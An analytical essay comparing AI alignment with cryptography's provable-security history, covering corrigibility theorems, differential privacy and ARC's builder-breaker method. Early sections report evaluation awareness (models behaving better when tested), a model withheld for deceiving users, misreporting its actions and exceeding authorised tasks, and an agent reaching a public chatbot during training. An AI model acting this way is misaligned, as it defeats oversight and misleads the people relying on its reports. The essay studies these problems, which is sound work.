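One reason the tests might stop finding it is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a lot about its test environment. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Suppose those were the shares of tests that a model recognised, and that it misbehaved half the time when it didn't recognise a test and never when it did. Its measured rate of misbehaviour would fall from 49% to about 40%, though it would behave no better outside the tests.

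A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, so awareness alone doesn't show that the results are wrong, but evaluators have to find out whether it affects them. Reading a model's written reasoning can help. Training the model to make that reasoning look better could teach it to hide its intentions, and METR praises OpenAI for not doing this. But METR thinks the usual pre-release tests can't rule out successful evasion, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval of its report, although it says the review didn't change its conclusions.

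### The model OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. The model also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in either respect.

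This is a serious counterexample to the idea that alignment failures are too vague to recognise. Evaluators can compare a model's account of its actions with a log of what it did, much as an engineer compares a decoded message with the original. They can also check whether an action stayed within the user's limits, at least when those limits are clear. OpenAI accepted the result despite a commercial reason not to, as the inventor of Dai's generator eventually did.

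Monitoring also caught an incident with a different OpenAI model that month. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an agent that should have been offline during training reached a public chatbot on 20 September. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI knew that Astra had failed but not why. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to investigate the cause. The model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. The attack on the toy generator is more informative, because it shows exactly which part of the design makes the output predictable.

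In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) thinks OpenAI made the right decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Anyone with a few outputs from Dai's generator could have confirmed the attack. With Astra, OpenAI ran the tests, set the passing standard and judged the result. If the model had passed, outsiders would have had much less evidence to judge by than they do with a cipher that has been public for twenty-five years.

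## Whether the target can be defined and agreed

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for deceiving people and overstepping its authority, faults that hardly anyone would defend. But an alignment theorem needs an agreed specification, not just a list of faults. Cryptographers found one for secrecy, and they had an unusual kind of evidence that it was right.

### Two definitions of secrecy

Goldwasser and Micali (1982) wanted even an opponent who knows how the encryption works to learn nothing about a message from its ciphertext. *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* makes this goal precise in two ways.

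Their definition of semantic security requires that an attacker who has seen the ciphertext be hardly any better at guessing any fact about the message than someone who knows only what sort of messages the sender tends to send. Such a fact could be the last digit of a bank transfer. Their other definition, indistinguishability, is the guessing game from the first section, in which the attacker has to tell which of two messages the challenger encrypted.

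A cipher that meets either definition meets both, even though semantic security seems to demand much more, since it covers every fact about every kind of message. *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* (Dodis and Ruhl, 1999) gives a proof short enough for a classroom by limiting semantic security to facts that an attacker could check if they had the message.

Suppose the last digit of a transfer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and an attacker who sees the ciphertext guesses it correctly 30% of the time, compared with 10% for a blind guess. Anyone can use that attacker to win the guessing game.

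1. Pick two transfers at random, submit them, and receive the encryption of one.
2. Ask the attacker for the last digit.
3. If the answer matches only one of the two transfers, name that one. Otherwise toss a coin.

The attacker's answer matches the encrypted transfer 30% of the time. It matches the other one only 10% of the time, because the ciphertext contains no information about it. The chance of winning is therefore

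1/2 + (0.30 − 0.10)/2 = 60%.

This is an average over random pairs, so at least one pair must give 60% or better. The player can therefore beat a cipher that leaks a fact by submitting that pair.

The other direction is easier. If an attacker can tell two particular messages apart, and a sender only ever sends those two, equally often, then the attacker can correctly guess a fact about the message, namely which of the two it is, more than half the time.

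A third definition came from Andrew Yao, who asked whether the ciphertext would help anyone compress the message. Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1987) compared all three in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*. An MIT thesis, *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (1986), shows that the definitions, which it describes as very different, are "essentially equivalent".

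The equivalence is good evidence for the definitions. If Goldwasser and Micali's game had only reflected their taste, someone starting from a different idea would probably have approved a different set of ciphers. Lecture notes from Boston University describe the equivalence as surprising to many people, and treat further equivalent definitions as a sign that cryptographers' understanding of encryption is robust. The definitions could still all miss the same thing. For instance, all three describe an attacker who reads ciphertexts but not one who tampers with them.

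The definitions also leave out the political question of who should have secrecy. Police forces and privacy campaigners have argued for decades about whether suspects should have ciphers that nobody else can read. Both sides mean the same thing by secrecy, and the police object to these ciphers because they provide it.

### One request, five targets

Researchers have proposed at least five things that an aligned AI might do: follow instructions, follow the intent behind them, promote human values, accept correction, or avoid catastrophe. These often require the same behavior, but they can require different behavior even for a fairly ordinary request.

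Suppose the owner of a pharmacy chain tells an AI agent to cut the cost of her stock by 20% this month. She expects it to trim the slow-selling cosmetics. She also intends to drop an unprofitable drug that a few dozen patients depend on.

An agent that only follows instructions could cancel the next order of insulin, since that saves enough money and she never said which goods to cut. An agent that follows her intent will leave the insulin alone, trim the cosmetics and drop the unprofitable drug. An agent that promotes human values might keep the drug because the patients' health matters more than the saving.

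To accept correction, the agent must stop or change course when the owner says so, even if it has good reason to think she is wrong. This has little to do with which goods it picks. Avoiding catastrophe rules out very little here, and whether it rules out even cancelling the insulin depends on how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

Cryptographers proved that their rival definitions of secrecy were equivalent. By contrast, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that two of these targets, corrigibility (accepting correction) and net human benefit (leaving the person better off on average), do not imply each other. An assistant that always waits for permission is corrigible, but it will do harm if its owner approves harmful plans. An assistant that disables its off switch and then does excellent work is beneficial but not corrigible.

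The proof is progress because it shows that people who argue for these two targets want different things, but it can't establish which target they should want.

One way around this problem is to leave the person unspecified, as definitions of secrecy do. Alignment could mean doing whatever a given user values, and whose values should count would then be a separate, political question. Goldwasser considered applying cryptography to alignment but had trouble with the word "values". She told Quanta Magazine, in *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), that human values seem to be "a moving target".

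A definition can allow for changes in the user's values by referring to what the user values at the time, but an AI system can cause some of those changes. An agent that persuaded the pharmacist to stop caring about her patients would then score better for dropping the drug. Ciphers don't have this problem, because encrypting a message doesn't change what its sender wants to keep secret.

### When two pictures mean the same thing

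Human values are extremely hard to define, but researchers have had trouble defining much narrower targets too. For example, an image classifier should give two pictures the same label if they show the same thing. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, describes the attempt to replace "show the same thing" with a distance between pixel values.

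Distance is a poor substitute. A colour photograph of a road sign showing 30 might be 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. Brightening every value by 0.1 moves the picture a distance of about 39, by the measure used in the robustness certificates described earlier, and the sign still shows 30. Blackening 200 white pixels to turn the 3 into an 8 moves it only about 24. Any distance limit that allows the harmless change therefore also allows the dangerous one.

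Marinov and Fitzgerald give more practical examples, such as stickers on a stop sign and changes in lighting, which exceed any plausible limit on distance but don't change the meaning. Some limit is still needed, since an unrestricted attacker could repaint the stop sign as a yield sign. The natural rule is to allow any change that leaves the same kind of object in the picture. But nobody has precisely defined "the same kind of object", although people apply the idea without effort.

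Goldwasser and several colleagues avoided the problem in 2020 by changing the goal so that the classifier may answer "I don't know". Given a new picture, their classifier looks for two labelling rules that both fit all its training examples but assign this picture different labels. If it finds such a pair, it abstains. Otherwise, it gives the label assigned by all the rules that fit. The proof doesn't need a definition of sameness, but it assumes that the correct labelling is one of the rules under consideration.

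With enough training examples, the classifier will rarely abstain on ordinary pictures. It may abstain constantly in conditions it has never seen, such as heavy snow, which is acceptable if a driver can take over. Allowing abstention is a good way to get a theorem, but the theorem is about a different goal from the one researchers started with, and users have to decide whether the new goal is good enough.

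### Differential privacy

Differential privacy lies between secrecy and alignment. It has an accepted mathematical definition, but people still fight over how to use it.

The problem is to publish statistics about a group without revealing much about anyone in it. The usual solution is to add random noise. A publishing method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

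P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

Changing one person's data can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. When ε is 0, the results don't depend on anyone's data and are useless. Larger values of ε allow more accurate statistics but give less privacy.

An old survey technique illustrates this. To ask people whether they have ever taken illegal drugs, a researcher has each person toss a coin in private. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has taken drugs says "yes" three quarters of the time, and someone who hasn't says it one quarter of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Any individual's "yes" could be due to the coin, but the researcher can still estimate the share of people who have taken drugs. If 40% of the answers are "yes", about 30% of the people have taken drugs, since 0.25 +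 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.40.

At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. Suppose a snoop knows everyone else's data and thinks there is a 10% chance that the one remaining person has a certain illness. After seeing the published results, the snoop can raise that estimate to at most about 23%.

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 data that states use to redraw voting districts. In June 2021 it set ε at 19.61, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing. It used a slightly looser version of the definition, which allows a tiny chance that the bound fails. At 19.61 the factor is about 330 million, so the snoop who started at 10% could in principle end up practically certain.

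If the drug survey used that value, each person would give a false answer about once in 330 million times, which is roughly one false answer if the entire US population took the survey. The comparison is a little unfair to the bureau, because it divided the 19.61 among a great many statistics, so each one is noisier than it would be with the full amount. The factor also describes a worst case, and a real snoop may learn far less. But the mathematical guarantee at this level is weak, and anyone who thinks the data are well protected needs some other reason.

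The bureau had released test versions with ε at 4.5 and 12.2 before settling on 19.61. Researchers and local officials wanted accurate counts for small areas. Alabama sued to stop the bureau from using the method at all, arguing that the altered counts would be unfit for drawing districts, but a federal court refused to block it. The demographer Steven Ruggles and his colleagues had also disputed the definition itself, arguing in 2019 that it was stricter than census law required.

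Cynthia Dwork, who helped introduce differential privacy in 2006, wrote in 2008 that choosing ε is essentially a social question. She had in mind values from 0.01 to about 1.1.

Encryption also leaves a number open, the maximum advantage an attacker may have. Nobody sues a government over it, because a longer key takes almost no extra computation and everyone can have more security than they need. With census data, every gain in privacy reduces accuracy, so people who want different things from the data have a reason to fight over the number.

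Alignment is more like the census. An agent that asks permission before every step is safer but less useful. Even if researchers agreed on a definition of acceptable risk, developers, users and bystanders would probably disagree about how much risk to accept. A definition would still help them see what they disagree about, as Alabama and the bureau could when they argued over a specific number.

### What agreement costs

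People who share an aim may also need a long discussion to agree on the details. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, also by Nayebi, treats alignment as a conversation and calculates how long that conversation has to be.

Slides for a talk by Nayebi (2025), *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, introduce the set-up with a human, Alice, and a robot, Rob. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. Alice and Rob have different information and different starting beliefs about which state they are in. They exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores differ by at most a tolerance t on every objective.

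With N agents and M objectives, Nayebi proves that there are cases in which any method needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/t)

bits of communication. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this figure, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

This bound alone doesn't support the paper's conclusion that encoding all human values is inherently intractable. If we ignore a constant that the bound leaves unspecified, 1,000 agents with 1,000 objectives and a tolerance of 0.01 need about 6.6 billion bits, which is less than a gigabyte. For all eight billion people to agree on one objective would take about seven gigabytes each. No one could read that much, but computers handle such amounts every day. The number of bits becomes unmanageable only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for example if every state of the world needs its own.

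A stronger result in the same paper is more worrying. It covers agents who first reconcile their starting beliefs through messages in which no single bit changes anyone's mind very much. In the hardest cases, the amount these agents must communicate also grows with the number of possible states, even if there are only a few objectives. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10^30 states.

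Nayebi assumes that the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, that messages arrive intact, and that no outsider interferes. These generous assumptions strengthen the result, since real people would do worse. The weakness is that the bounds describe the hardest possible beliefs and objectives. Real people already share many beliefs, so their conversation might be much shorter.

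The formal criterion also assumes that every agent estimates the same objectives. The pharmacist and her patients could agree exactly on how much money she would save by dropping the drug and how many people would fall ill. They would then meet Nayebi's standard for agreement, but they would still disagree about whether she should drop it.

### Accepting correction as a narrower target

Nayebi advises agreeing on a few objectives rather than trying to capture all human values. Nayebi notes in the slides that making a sandwich requires much less agreement than running a nuclear power plant. For systems that could do serious harm, Nayebi proposes corrigibility as the small target that most people could accept.

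Nate Soares and colleagues set out five requirements for corrigibility in 2015. The AI should shut down when asked. It shouldn't stop people from pressing the shutdown button or try to get the button pressed. Any new agents it creates should obey shutdown commands. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal.

Nayebi proves that no single reward can secure all five properties in every environment of a certain kind, including those where the agent can replace its reward with a larger one. Nayebi instead proposes giving the agent five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights on these scores must be far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for failing to defer.

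In the simplest version, the agent can act at once, propose an action and wait for approval, or shut itself down. It scores +1 for deference if it waits and −1 otherwise. For example, suppose the weights are 10, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Waiting then gains the agent 20 points over acting at once. The most it could lose by waiting is 18 points: 5 on the switch, 8 on truthfulness, 3 on irreversible effects and 2 on the task. An agent that maximises the total score will therefore always wait.

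This theorem nearly restates the scoring rule, but it establishes that no combination of other incentives can override deference. It assumes that the agent maximises these scores, and nobody knows how to ensure that a trained network does.

Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, and to agents that have learned the scores slightly wrong. The bound on the chance of failure is proportional to the size of the errors, but the theorem requires the safety margins between the weights to exceed a quantity that grows with how much the agent cares about the future. Given the ordering of the weights, this is possible only if the agent values the next round less than a ninth as much as the current one. The long-term planners that people worry about value the future far more than that. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. For an agent that values each round a twentieth as much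 as the one before, one factor in the bound reaches about 168,000 after five rounds.

Definitions of corrigibility also haven't converged as those of secrecy did. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes an agent that provably meets all five of the 2015 requirements but is still less corrigible than people would like. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) compares two definitions of its own. "Shutdown alignment" requires less human oversight, but "shutdown instructability" better preserves people's autonomy. Choosing between them requires a value judgment about how much autonomy is worth.

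Still, corrigibility is easier to agree on than human values in one respect, because its definition can leave open who holds the off switch, much as the definition of secrecy leaves open who holds the key. A regulator and a company could disagree about which of them should control an AI system and still agree on what it means for the system to obey.

This separation no longer holds once we ask whether a corrigible system will do any good. Corrigibility doesn't imply benefit, so to guarantee benefit Nayebi has to add two conditions from Carey and Everitt. Caution means that shutting the system down does no harm on average. Vigilance means that the person always shuts it down when, as far as they can tell, its plan is worse than stopping. Carey and Everitt call both conditions "value-laden" because the definitions refer to what the person truly values. If the pharmacist lets the agent drop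 the drug, whether she counts as vigilant depends on whether the definition of her values includes the patients.

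## Whether the two fields were ever as orderly as the comparison assumes

Corrigibility is only one of the terms that alignment researchers define in conflicting ways. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that "alignment" itself has many definitions, some of them incompatible. A common definition requires an AI's goals, values and behaviour to be consistent with what its creators or operators intended. But scientists don't know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so most research deals only with behaviour. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that "alignment" can mean alignment with one user's wishes or with the values of a whole society.

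Theorists can reply that cryptographers also had no adequate definition of security until they did the theory. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* credits complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, with giving cryptographers their definitions and proofs, and argues that language models need formal definitions too. On this view, the lack of an agreed specification for alignment shows only that the theory isn't finished.

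### How secrecy was redefined

Shannon published his definition of perfect secrecy in 1949. A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the probability of any message. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that a general has ordered an attack should still think so after intercepting his encrypted message. The one-time pad meets this standard, but practical ciphers with short keys can't, and for three decades cryptographers had no good definition of security for them.

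Cryptographers designed ciphers anyway, such as RSA in 1977. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient has the private key to decrypt it. In its original form, RSA always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, so an attacker in the guessing game can encrypt both messages with the public key and see which result matches the ciphertext they were given. If a client only ever sent a stockbroker "buy" or "sell", an eavesdropper could read every order this way.

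Some attempted definitions were worse. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, recalls one that required only that nobody could work out the key. A "cipher" that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged would pass. Another required that nobody could recover the whole message, which allows a cipher to scramble the second half and leave the first half readable. Designers correctly proved that their schemes met definitions like these, but the definitions were too weak, and attackers later broke the schemes.

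Goldwasser and Micali's 1982 definitions solved this problem for an attacker who only reads ciphertexts. Around 1990, theorists began to consider an attacker who can also get ciphertexts decrypted. In the resulting version of the guessing game, which Shoup describes in *OAEP Reconsidered*, the attacker can get the decryption of any ciphertext except the one they have to identify, both before and after receiving that one.

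The one-time pad is perfectly secure against an eavesdropper, but an attacker who can tamper with messages can always win this game against it. Suppose the two messages are 0000 and 1111, and the attacker receives the ciphertext 1011. They flip the last bit and ask for the decryption of 1010, which the rules allow. The result is 0001 if the message was 0000, and 1110 if it was 1111.

In 1998, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* showed that a chosen-ciphertext attack could succeed with only one bit per message, and that web servers were revealing that bit. Many people had considered the attack purely theoretical because they assumed no sensible recipient would decrypt messages for an attacker.

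The servers used SSL 3.0, a protocol for protecting web traffic. A browser put a secret into a standard format that began with two fixed bytes, then encrypted it with RSA. The server returned an error if a decrypted message had the wrong format, so an attacker could learn whether any ciphertext decrypted to the right format.

RSA also lets an attacker multiply a message without knowing what it is. Suppose a toy version encrypts m by cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 55, so that 7 becomes 13. An attacker who sees 13 can multiply it by 2³ and get 104, which leaves a remainder of 49. That is the encryption of 14, which is twice the hidden message.

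Bleichenbacher's attacker multiplies a captured message by many numbers and sends each result to the server. Most attempts produce an error. When one doesn't, the attacker knows that the multiplied message begins with the two fixed bytes, which limits what the original could be. Once only one range of possibilities is left, each further success cuts it roughly in half. Bleichenbacher estimated that about a million attempts would usually be enough to decrypt a message sent with a 1,024-bit key.

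Theorists had therefore defined the attack about seven years before anyone showed that it worked on a widely used protocol. This is probably the best evidence for the theorists' defence, and Goldreich similarly says that problems people once dismissed as contrived later harmed real systems. But the first schemes to meet the new definition were too slow for practical use, and SSL's engineers had adopted a format that nobody had proved secure.

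### Where proved systems broke

*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) divides a security proof into four parts: a description of the system, a definition of the attacker, a set of assumptions, and the proof itself. Each part has failed in at least one well-known case.

After Bleichenbacher's attack, the RSA standard added a scheme called OAEP, which Bellare and Rogaway had published in 1994. It mixes the message with random data before encrypting it, so that the recipient will almost certainly reject an altered ciphertext. Most cryptographers believed that Bellare and Rogaway had proved OAEP secure against an attacker who can request decryptions of other ciphertexts both before and after seeing the one they want to break.

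In 2001 Shoup showed that the original security proof for OAEP covered only a weaker attacker, who must stop asking for decryptions after receiving the target ciphertext. The proof relied on a program that could answer the attacker's requests without the private key by looking through the attacker's earlier calculations. But once the target ciphertext exists, the program may also need a random value that the sender used to make it, and the attacker's calculations might not include that value. Shoup also proved that no standard reduction could fill the gap for OAEP in general, that is, when the scheme may be used with functions other than RSA.

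The original proof failed, but the version with RSA turned out to be secure anyway because of special algebraic properties of RSA. Shoup writes that this was "essentially by accident, rather than by design". He proved it for one common setting of RSA. Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, who had seen an early version of his paper, extended the result to all settings in *RSA-OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (2000).

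OCB2, which encrypts messages and detects tampering, fared worse. Its designer published it in 2004 with a proof, and it became an international standard in 2009. Inoue and Minematsu (2018) showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that an attacker who obtained the encryption of a single suitable message could forge another. They wrote that their attack didn't reveal the contents of messages, but other researchers soon found attacks that did. Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) combined the results in a longer paper with the same title.

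The mistake was in how OCB2 uses one of its components, which is secure only under conditions that OCB2 doesn't always meet. Two related designs, OCB1 and OCB3, are unaffected. The cryptographer Bernstein (2018) still called the story "terrifying", because OCB2 had both a security proof and the approval of a standards body.

The hardness assumption failed for SIKE, a candidate in the US government's competition to find encryption that could resist quantum computers. According to Castryck and Decru's *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023), the method behind SIKE dated from 2011, and SIKE reached the fourth round on 5 July 2022. Castryck and Decru broke it before the end of that month.

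SIKE's security depends on how hard it is to find a secret map between two elliptic curves, which are sets of points that satisfy a certain kind of equation. SIKE also publishes where the map sends a few points so that two people can agree on a key. Its designers had to assume that this information wouldn't help an attacker. Onuki (2022) explains in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について* that the key-recovery attack uses exactly these points. No known attack can efficiently find the map without them.

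For the smallest version of SIKE proposed as a standard, the best general attack known before then would have taken about 2^108 steps. The key-guessing machine from the earlier section, at 10^18 steps per second, would need more than ten million years to run it. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) reports that the new attack took less than an hour on that version and about 20 hours on the strongest. Jao, who had co-invented the underlying method, accepted the result on 30 July in *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022). He mentioned a change to SIKE that might block the attack, but warned that "attacks always get better, never worse".

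Security proofs for TLS, the successor to SSL, repeatedly defined the attacker too narrowly. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that TLS combined encryption and tamper detection securely, but his model left out the padding that TLS adds to messages. In 2003 researchers showed that recipients took different amounts of time to respond to bad padding and to other errors, which let an attacker recover parts of a message. The next version of TLS removed most of this timing difference. A 2011 proof assumed that recipients never reveal why they reject a message, but in 2013 two researchers used the small remaining timing difference for another attack. Designers removed this form of encryption from the 2018 version.

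Koblitz and Menezes doubt that any definition can cover every leak of this kind, because leaks depend on the device, the programming and how close the attacker can get. A definition can also miss attacks that made no sense when theorists wrote it. The standard definition of security for digital signatures, from 1984, requires that nobody can forge Alice's signature, but it doesn't stop Bob from creating his own key that makes Alice's signature look like his. Nobody had much reason to do this with a signed letter, but in an online lottery Bob could use it to claim Alice's winning ticket. In 2015 someone found a similar weakness in a draft protocol for issuing website certificates, and its designers fixed it before launch.

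For Bluetooth, the proof described a slightly different system from the one in use. Two devices agree on a key by exchanging points on an elliptic curve, each with an x and a y coordinate. The devices then display six-digit codes, and the owner checks that they match. Yehuda Lindell's 2009 proof assumed that the codes depended on both coordinates, but real devices used only x. In 2018 Biham and Neumann showed that an attacker between the devices could replace both y coordinates with zero. The codes would still match, and a quarter of the time both devices would end up with the key 0.

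### The argument over provable security

Koblitz and Menezes began their criticism well before most of these failures. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), they argued that the theorem-proof style of mathematics has limited relevance to cryptography and often produces confusing and misleading papers. They would rather call a security proof an "argument", because people expect to be able to question an argument but tend to accept a proof without reading it.

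Koblitz and Menezes's 2019 overview lists ten important security claims with flawed proofs. Going by publication dates, other researchers took between two and eleven years to explain the errors. Koblitz and Menezes blame pressure to publish and reviewers who don't read long appendices. They also object to proofs based on new, contrived assumptions that hardly anyone has tried to break. They quote a warning from Goldwasser and Yael Kalai that cryptographers could end up simply assuming the scheme itself is secure.

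They don't reject proofs altogether. They say proofs encourage precision and rule out some kinds of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest. If a designer can't get a proof to work, that may also point to a real weakness.

Goldreich, replying to an earlier version of their criticism, called it "utterly wrong". He thinks a designer's intuitions are a poor guide to security because an attacker will usually do something the designer didn't expect. He says the important change in the 1980s was in what cryptographers proved, and that people blame proofs for failures caused by bad definitions. He accepts that researchers make mistakes, but concludes that they should do the mathematics more carefully. He adds that schemes based on intuition have failed much more often, but gives no figures.

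The later failures give both sides some support. Goldreich's explanation works well for TLS, where the security definition left out something attackers could see, but less well for OCB2, whose users relied on a flawed proof for fourteen years. Still, Koblitz and Menezes can't show that those users would have been safer with a design that had no proof, and it took mathematical analysis to find the error.

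The two sides also disagree about how much a good track record should count. Many proofs, including the one for OAEP, treat a hash function, which is a public procedure for scrambling data, as if its outputs were truly random. Koblitz and Menezes accept this method because, in more than twenty years, researchers have made it fail only in artificial examples. Goldreich considers the method a useful check but would abolish it because people mistake it for a guarantee. Alignment theorists also make idealised assumptions, such as perfectly rational agents, but have no comparable track record for judging which ones are safe.

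Even a formal definition can fail to rule anything out. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), the computer scientist Richard Lipton describes a researcher who had written a formula that was supposed to mean his operating system leaked no information. Lipton proved that every function satisfies the formula. The researcher wasn't embarrassed and said they would have to find another one. Kosoy faces a similar risk in defining agents, since any behaviour is ideal for some goal.

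### Codes that existed only on paper

Coding theorists had a good definition from the start, but in 1948 Shannon proved only that good codes exist. Costello and Forney write in *Channel Coding* that the field's main aim for the next half century was to find practical codes near his limit for "well-understood channels".

*Polar Codes* (2013) describes an early solution by David Forney that combines a short code that performs close to the limit with a longer one that corrects the remaining errors. The receiver decodes the short code by comparing the received block with every block the sender could have sent. Halving the gap to the limit requires making the short code about four times as long. At a rate of one half, lengthening it from 100 bits to 400 raises the number of blocks to compare from 2^50 to 2^200. So the construction was explicit, but nobody could use it very close to the limit.

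The codes that finally came close to the Shannon limit owed a lot to experiment. Robert Gallager invented one family, low-density parity-check codes, in the early 1960s, but most researchers ignored them for about thirty years because the computers of the time were too weak to use them well. In 1993 French engineers announced turbo codes, which they had developed largely by trial and error. Theorists worked out why turbo codes performed so well only afterwards.

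The simple model of noise was also wrong for many real channels. It assumes that each bit has the same chance of flipping, whatever happens to its neighbours. But a scratch on a compact disc damages a long run of bits together, and a mobile phone's signal can fade for a moment when its owner walks behind a building.

Suppose a sender transmits each bit of a 1,000-bit message five times, and the receiver takes a majority vote on each bit. If the sender repeats each bit five times in a row, a burst that flips three neighbouring bits can cause a mistake. If the sender instead transmits the whole message five times, a burst of 2,000 flipped bits flips only two of the five copies of each bit, and every vote is still correct. The two methods perform equally well against independent errors, so a simple model that assumes such errors gives no reason to prefer the second.

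Fading causes a different problem. Suppose a line flips 1% of bits in good conditions and 30% during a fade. By the formula from the first section, its capacity drops from about 0.92 to about 0.12. A code with a rate of one half will work well most of the time but fail completely during a fade.

Engineers could correct their model of the channel because they could measure the channel. They sent known data, saw that the errors came in clusters, and designed codes and models for clustered errors. Modern phones test their connection continually and adjust the code as conditions change. An alignment theorist whose model of training is wrong may have no equivalent test, especially if the model fails only in situations that haven't arisen yet.

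### Is alignment at an early stage?

The history supports part of the theorists' defence. Theory did produce the good definitions, but only more than thirty years after Shannon's paper on secrecy, and cryptographers were still finding gaps in them decades later. So alignment's lack of an agreed definition isn't strong evidence that it can't have one. But the history also weakens the theorists' premise that abstract theory came first and practical systems followed, since RSA came before an adequate definition of its security and turbo codes came before an explanation of why they worked.

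However, cryptographers could recognise some failures before they had a definition of security. A cipher that sends its messages unchanged is obviously insecure, so any definition it satisfied had to be wrong. When Allied codebreakers read a German order, the cipher had failed by any standard, even though the Germans didn't know it. Failures were even easier to recognise in coding theory, because each bit arrives either right or wrong.

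Alignment researchers have some clear cases too. A definition is bad if it counts the attack on Hugging Face, or an AI seizing control of its own reward, as aligned behaviour. Theorists can use such cases to improve definitions of fairly narrow properties, such as staying within an authorised task or reporting actions truthfully. The early-stage comparison is reasonable for these properties.

It is much weaker for human values. When the pharmacy agent has to decide whether to drop an unprofitable drug, people who know all the facts may still disagree about the right answer. A definition that implies it should keep the drug can't be refuted the way Goldreich's examples refuted the early definitions of secrecy. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* goes further, arguing that alignment assumes a stable and identifiable set of human intentions or values that may not exist. If so,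 the field isn't in the early stages of finding a definition, because there is nothing to define. The current disagreement doesn't prove this, since people in 1975 couldn't have agreed on a definition of secrecy for practical ciphers either.

The same paper argues that even well-aligned systems could cause harm when they interact with one another and with people. OCB2 is a small example. Its component was secure under the right conditions, but the larger design used it in a way that caused the failure. A theory of single agents could mature as cryptography did and still not solve this problem.

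Cryptographers could also learn from systems in use. Engineers could replace a broken version of TLS, and the standards body began withdrawing OCB2. Theory-first researchers want definitions before anyone relies on very powerful AI, because they fear some failures will be irreversible. So they can't count on the process that corrected cryptography's definitions, except where today's weaker systems fail in the same ways as later ones would.

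## Which working habits carry over

Alignment researchers can still copy how cryptographers and coding theorists work, and several groups have tried. These habits may be useful even if the two fields are a poor guide to how alignment will turn out. But cryptographers and coding theorists mostly worked on problems with a clear specification. Alignment lacks one, so its researchers have to use some assumption instead.

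### Propose a method, then defeat it

ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge uses a method of Christiano's that resembles cryptanalysis. A "builder" proposes a training method, a "breaker" describes a case that defeats it, and the builder then makes another proposal.

The report's main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, the AI may know that the diamond is gone even though the video looks normal. The builder wants to train a "reporter", an extra component that answers questions about what the AI knows.

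1. The builder trains the reporter on cases where people know the answer. The breaker replies that it may learn to say what a person watching the cameras would believe. That is correct in all of those cases but wrong once a thief has fooled the cameras.
2. The builder penalises reporters that use a lot of computation, since simulating a person should take more work than reading out what the AI knows. The breaker replies that the AI may represent the world so differently from people that translating its knowledge takes even more.
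3. The builder gives people AI assistants so that they can label harder cases. The breaker replies that a more capable AI will still know things that they can't work out.

ARC found no method that survived every such reply, but the exercise made the problem much clearer, and ARC went on to more formal questions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) now lists two of them among its own open problems. One is whether there is a class of programs that defenders can efficiently protect against hidden triggers but can't efficiently learn. The other is, roughly, a conjecture that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason.

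The breaker doesn't have to build the AI, which is a great advantage when building it might be dangerous. But unlike Dai's attack on the random-number generator, the breaker's story defeats a method only if other people find it plausible. ARC counts any plausible story as a defeat, so it should mostly err by rejecting methods that would have worked. It also works without a definition of what an AI "knows", by assuming that there are clear cases, such as the missing diamond, and trying to solve those.

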